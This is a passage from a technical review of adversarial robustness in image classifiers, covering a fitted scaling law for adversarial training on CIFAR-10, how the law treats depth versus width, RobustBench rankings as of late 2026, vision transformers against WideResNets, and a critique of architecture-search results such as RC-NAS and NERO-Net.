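Most tests of the rules so far come from the groups that proposed them. Since 2023, other researchers have trained hundreds of standard WRNs of different sizes, set new records on CIFAR-10 and searched for networks that beat the RobustResNets. They seldom varied the ratio of depth to width at a fixed size, but their results help show how much the remaining gains matter.

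### A scaling law for adversarial training

A scaling law predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted one for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255. They trained eight standard WRNs, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images from several generative models. To measure the quality of the images, they used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of synthetic and real images and is zero for a perfect match. With their fitted constants, the test loss is

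$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. The third is a floor that remains however large both become, and poorer images raise it.

A straight-line fit converts these losses into accuracy under CW-40. The floor corresponds to about 90%, the plateau the paper predicts, with perfect images, but only about 84% (calculated here) with images from the study's best generator, which had an FID of 1.65. Accuracy approaches either limit slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human-level accuracy would take about 10³⁰ training FLOPs, counting multiplications and additions separately, while their largest run took a little over 10²¹.

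Invalid test images may account for part of the missing 10%. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. The team counted 727 of these as invalid because too few of the four recognized the original class. If people could label all the other test images correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau. However, three people from one research group are a small sample.

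Under the law, the network size N that minimizes the loss at fixed training compute grows as about FLOPs^0.48. A second method, which picks the best network at each budget from the training curves, gave an exponent of 0.56 with good synthetic images and 0.73 with the poorest. With good images, the best network for ten times the compute therefore has 3.0 to 3.6 times the parameters, and the rest of the added compute should go into more data. A compound scaling rule could then divide those parameters between depth and width. Under RobustScaling, both would grow by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5.

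By this standard, the previous record holder on CIFAR-10, a standard WRN-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images, was too large for the compute used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train WRN-82-8, which has 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 70.69% to 71.59%. With more compute, they trained WRN-94-16 (366 million parameters) on 500 million images and reached 73.71%.

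### What the law leaves out about shape

The law treats size as one number. The eight networks do differ in shape, as their depth shares show (calculated from the published depths and widening factors):

| Network | Parameters | Depth share |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4 | 6M | 0.50 |
| WRN-40-4 | 9M | 0.60 |
| WRN-82-4 | 20M | 0.76 |
| WRN-28-12 | 53M | 0.25 |
| WRN-58-12 | 122M | 0.43 |
| WRN-82-12 | 178M | 0.52 |
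| WRN-70-16 | 267M | 0.41 |
| WRN-82-16 | 316M | 0.45 |

No two of the networks have the same size but clearly different shapes. The two closest in size, WRN-70-16 and WRN-82-16, have nearly the same depth share. A shape effect of two percentage points would change the loss by less than 0.03, too little to see easily in the plotted curves.

WRN-82-8 allows a rough check because its depth share of 0.62 is much closer to RobustScaling's 0.7 than WRN-70-16's share of 0.41 is. With equal training compute, it could be trained on about 3.4 times as many images as WRN-70-16. The fitted law predicts that its smaller size and additional, slightly better data together put it about 0.7 points ahead (calculated here). The actual lead was 0.9 points, and the remaining 0.2 could be due to shape but could easily be noise. A better test would be to train WRN-34-13 on the same images, because it has almost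 the same number of parameters as WRN-82-8 but a depth share of 0.28.

The law also depends on the proportions of a standard WRN. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate training compute as 7,822 × N × D, where the constant is the product of the 27 forward passes in TRADES training, about 145 multiply-adds per parameter, and two. The WRN-A networks need about 272 multiply-adds per parameter (calculated here) because so little of their capacity is in the last stage. At a given parameter count, training one therefore takes nearly twice the compute the formula gives. The best N for a given compute budget would be different, and the constants in the loss might be too.

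Bartoldson and colleagues knew that the Ra version of WRN-70-16 was 0.38 points more robust, but they chose the standard WRN because it was widely used. The Ra network needs about 56% more multiply-adds. Under their scaling law, enlarging the standard network by 56% with the data fixed should add about 0.5 points (calculated here). So at this size and with this much data, the Ra recipe seems to gain no more than a standard WRN would from the same extra computation.

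A larger gain from changing a network's shape would be valuable because increasing its size helps so slowly. At the scale of WRN-70-16, gaining one percentage point through size alone takes about 2.7 times the parameters (this report's calculation).

### Slow returns to compute

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks for a smaller study from the previous year, *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023). They varied the loss, activation, number of attack steps, training length and use of one million synthetic images. They then grouped the runs into 19 ranges of training FLOPs and fitted a power law to the best run in each. Accuracy under AutoAttack grew as about FLOPs^0.01. With that exponent, a hundred times the compute would raise an accuracy of 55% to about 58%.

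The later study also found slow returns, even though its data grew with the budget. From WRN-82-8 to WRN-94-16, training compute rises about sevenfold and accuracy by 2.1 points, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.015 (calculated here). This is some evidence against the concern that the earlier exponent is too pessimistic because the power law has no plateau and the amount of synthetic data could not grow with the budget.

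Debenedetti and colleagues also trained a model to predict AutoAttack accuracy from the training settings. The use of synthetic data, the loss and the number of parameters mattered most. Model size mattered more when synthetic data were available, which is consistent with the RobustResNet comparisons, where larger models gained more under better training. The inputs did not include depth or width. The study used only WRN-28-10, WRN-34-10, WRN-34-20 and WRN-70-16, whose depth shares range from 0.20 to 0.41, so it included no deep, narrow networks.

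### Who leads the benchmark in late 2026

On CIFAR-10, RobustBench still ranks the standard WRN-94-16 first, with 73.71% robust accuracy. The same network ranks second when combined with MeanSparse, an operator added after training to suppress small variations in features. This version scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the operator lowers the figure to 73.10%. RobustBench accepts such stronger evaluations and ranks networks by their lowest known accuracy. WRN-82-8 ranks third.

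Ra WRN-70-16 is the highest-placed network that follows a robust scaling rule. It once held first place and is now fourth, with 71.07%. The standard WRN-70-16 that it narrowly beat is fifth. Shihua Huang et al. also submitted an A4 network trained with extra data, which scored 65.79%, about eight points below the current leader.

The same pattern holds on CIFAR-100. RobustBench ranks a standard WRN-70-16 first with 42.66% robust accuracy, and an adapted attack lowers the MeanSparse version of that network from 44.78% to 42.25%.

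Transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across the patches through a mechanism called attention instead of relying on convolutions, lead on ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a MeanSparse version of the transformer Swin-L as the most robust, with 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack at a limit of 4/255. An adapted attack might lower this figure too. Ra WRN-101-2, the best ImageNet network built with the width-depth ratio, scored 48.94% at the same limit. The training recipes also differ, so the 13-point gap does not isolate the effect of using a transformer.

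The leaderboard is also out of date. In July 2026, Bunzel counted 98 networks on its main CIFAR-10 list and 30 on the ImageNet list, none of them newer than 2024. Ranking first there is therefore weak evidence that nobody has done better since.

The rankings are weak evidence about shape because training recipe, data and size all vary between entries. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists several CIFAR-10 ranks and their architectures. One WRN-70-16 is fifth and another is 43rd, while a WRN-28-10 with about one seventh of their FLOPs is ninth. Differences in training can thus move one architecture by 38 places, whereas neighbouring entries at the top are only about half a point apart. The two WRN-70-16 variants in fourth and fifth place are more informative about shape because they had similar training, and their scores are almost equal.

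### Vision transformers on CIFAR-10

The best CIFAR-10 result also comes from a transformer, although the result is missing from the top of the leaderboard. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained the standard vision transformers ViT-B/2 and ViT-L/2 with ten-step TRADES and 50 million synthetic images. ViT-L/2 reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

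The table compares these transformers with the WRNs. Image counts include repeats and assume 50,000 images per epoch. The image counts, most of the multiply-add counts and the transformers' parameter counts are this report's own calculations.

| Network | Training images seen | Parameters | Multiply-adds | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 100M | 267M | 38.8G | 70.69% |
| Ra WRN-70-16 | 100M | 267M | 60.5G | 71.07% |
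| ViT-B/2 | 100M | 85M | 21.9G | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 100M | 302M | 78G | 72.17% |
| WRN-82-8 | 340M | 79M | 11.5G | 71.59% |
| ViT-B/2 | 300M | 85M | 21.9G | 72.52% |
| WRN-94-16 | 500M | 366M | 53G | 73.71% |
| ViT-L/2 | 500M | 302M | 78G | 74.97% |

With 100 million images, ViT-B/2 is 0.6 points more robust than WRN-70-16 and uses little more than half the FLOPs. Some of that lead comes from tuning. Wu and colleagues tried five weights for the TRADES penalty and kept the best one, 3. With the WRN's weight of 5, ViT-B/2 scored 70.98%. They also changed the optimizer, but this explains little of the lead, because it improved WRN-28-10 by only 0.1 points.

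The comparison at 500 million images depends on how one measures size. ViT-L/2 has fewer parameters than WRN-94-16 but needs about 1.5 times the FLOPs. By the scaling law for WRNs, those extra FLOPs would add roughly 0.4 points, so about 0.9 of the 1.3-point lead would remain at equal FLOPs (calculated here). The transformer also had only 50 million distinct synthetic images, compared with 300 million for the WRN. These results are fairly good evidence that transformers have overtaken standard WRNs on CIFAR-10 when training is long enough. It is less clear that they have overtaken every residual network, since nobody has trained a WRN-A network or a RobustResNet at this scale.

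Wu and colleagues take the Ra network's small gain as a sign that further changes to WRNs are unlikely to help much. That is reasonable for large networks with abundant data, the only setting in which that gain was observed. The Ra and RobustResNet designs had larger leads at smaller sizes and with less data.

### A survey of 36 existing models

Surveys of finished models have the same weakness as leaderboards. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models, including ResNets, transformers and models trained on images with captions. Their training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The paper measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that a model misclassifies after an attack.

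On average, the attack success rate was 13.4 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in parameters and 3.2 points lower for each tenfold increase in training data. Larger models also tended to have more training data (correlation 0.59), so neither slope isolates the effect of one factor. Zimmerli and colleagues note this for the data slope and also fit the two factors jointly. The models also differed in architecture and training method. Swinv2-L, for example, had a success rate of 16.8% with far less data than many less robust models.

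The attacks also differed greatly from AutoAttack. They included geometric masks, added objects, image corruptions and changes of artistic style, with no limit on perturbation size and no access to the model's gradients. The survey therefore supports the idea that larger models resist more kinds of disturbance, but it provides no evidence about how to divide an adversarially trained network's budget between depth and width.

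### Searches that compete with the 2023 rules

No independent group appears to have repeated the sweep that produced the depth share of 0.7. Later papers mostly use the RobustResNets as a baseline or cite them for a more general point. Bartoldson and colleagues, for instance, cite Shihua Huang et al. as evidence that larger models are more robust.

The most direct challenge is RC-NAS, the search by Wang and colleagues that shrinks a large WRN. At all four budgets, they report higher AutoAttack accuracy than the RobustResNets with somewhat fewer FLOPs and parameters:

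| Compared with | Parameters, RobustResNet / RC-NAS | Multiply-adds | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 19.2M / 18.8M | 5.11G / 4.98G | 54.42% / 57.66% | 26.75% / 29.35% |
| A2 | 39.0M / 37.4M | 10.8G / 9.67G | 55.49% / 58.68% | 27.68% / 30.79% |
| A3 | 75.9M / 68.5M | 19.9G / 18.4G | 55.84% / 59.21% | 28.48% / 31.75% |
| A4 | 147M / 129M | 39.4G / 35.8G | 56.29% / 59.98% | 29.00% / 32.02% |

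There are good reasons to doubt the gain of more than three points on CIFAR-10, which would be as large as the RobustResNets' own gain over standard WRNs and would suggest that fixed ratios waste much of the budget. In a separate test with PGD-20, Wang and colleagues raised the perturbation limit from 4/255 to 16/255, and the accuracy of their smallest network fell only from 61.05% to 60.15%. That drop is implausibly small. In the RobArch experiments on ImageNet, doubling the limit from 4/255 to 8/255 roughly halved robust accuracy. For RobustResNet-A2, the reported accuracy rises from 59.72% at 8/255 to 60.78% at 12/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the limit, because an attacker with the larger limit can still use every smaller perturbation.

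The main test may also have been easier for the searched networks than for the RobustResNets. From the description, Wang and colleagues seem to have computed the attacks on the original large WRN and then tested the searched network on the resulting images. Attacks usually work less well on a network they were not computed for. The RobustResNet scores in the table match those of Shihua Huang et al. to two decimals, so they probably come from direct attacks. Running AutoAttack directly on both sets of networks would settle the matter.

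In *NERO-Net*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) criticize the studies behind the robust rules for examining only adversarially trained residual networks, which makes it hard to tell what the architecture contributes by itself. They used an evolutionary search, which changed networks at random and kept the best ones. They gave each candidate ordinary training and scored it on a combination of clean accuracy and accuracy under a single-step attack.

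The search found a network that resists the single-step attack better than the starting network. With longer ordinary training, the new network correctly classified 44.8% of all test images under that attack at 8/255, compared with 38.0% for the starting network. But PGD-20 reduced the accuracy of both to almost zero. After adversarial training, the new network scored 33.96% under AutoAttack. (The 40% in the paper's abstract counts only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.) The starting network scored about 40% by the same measure, with 3.4 million parameters instead of 26.7 million.

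RobustResNet-A1 does much better with fewer parameters, though with a different training recipe. Valentim and colleagues suspect that their larger network needed more training and its own settings, and they may be right. Even so, their search improved robustness under ordinary training but reduced it under adversarial training. Their objection to the 2023 rules is therefore fair as a point about the effect of architecture alone, but choosing a network shape for adversarial training still requires comparing adversarially trained candidates.
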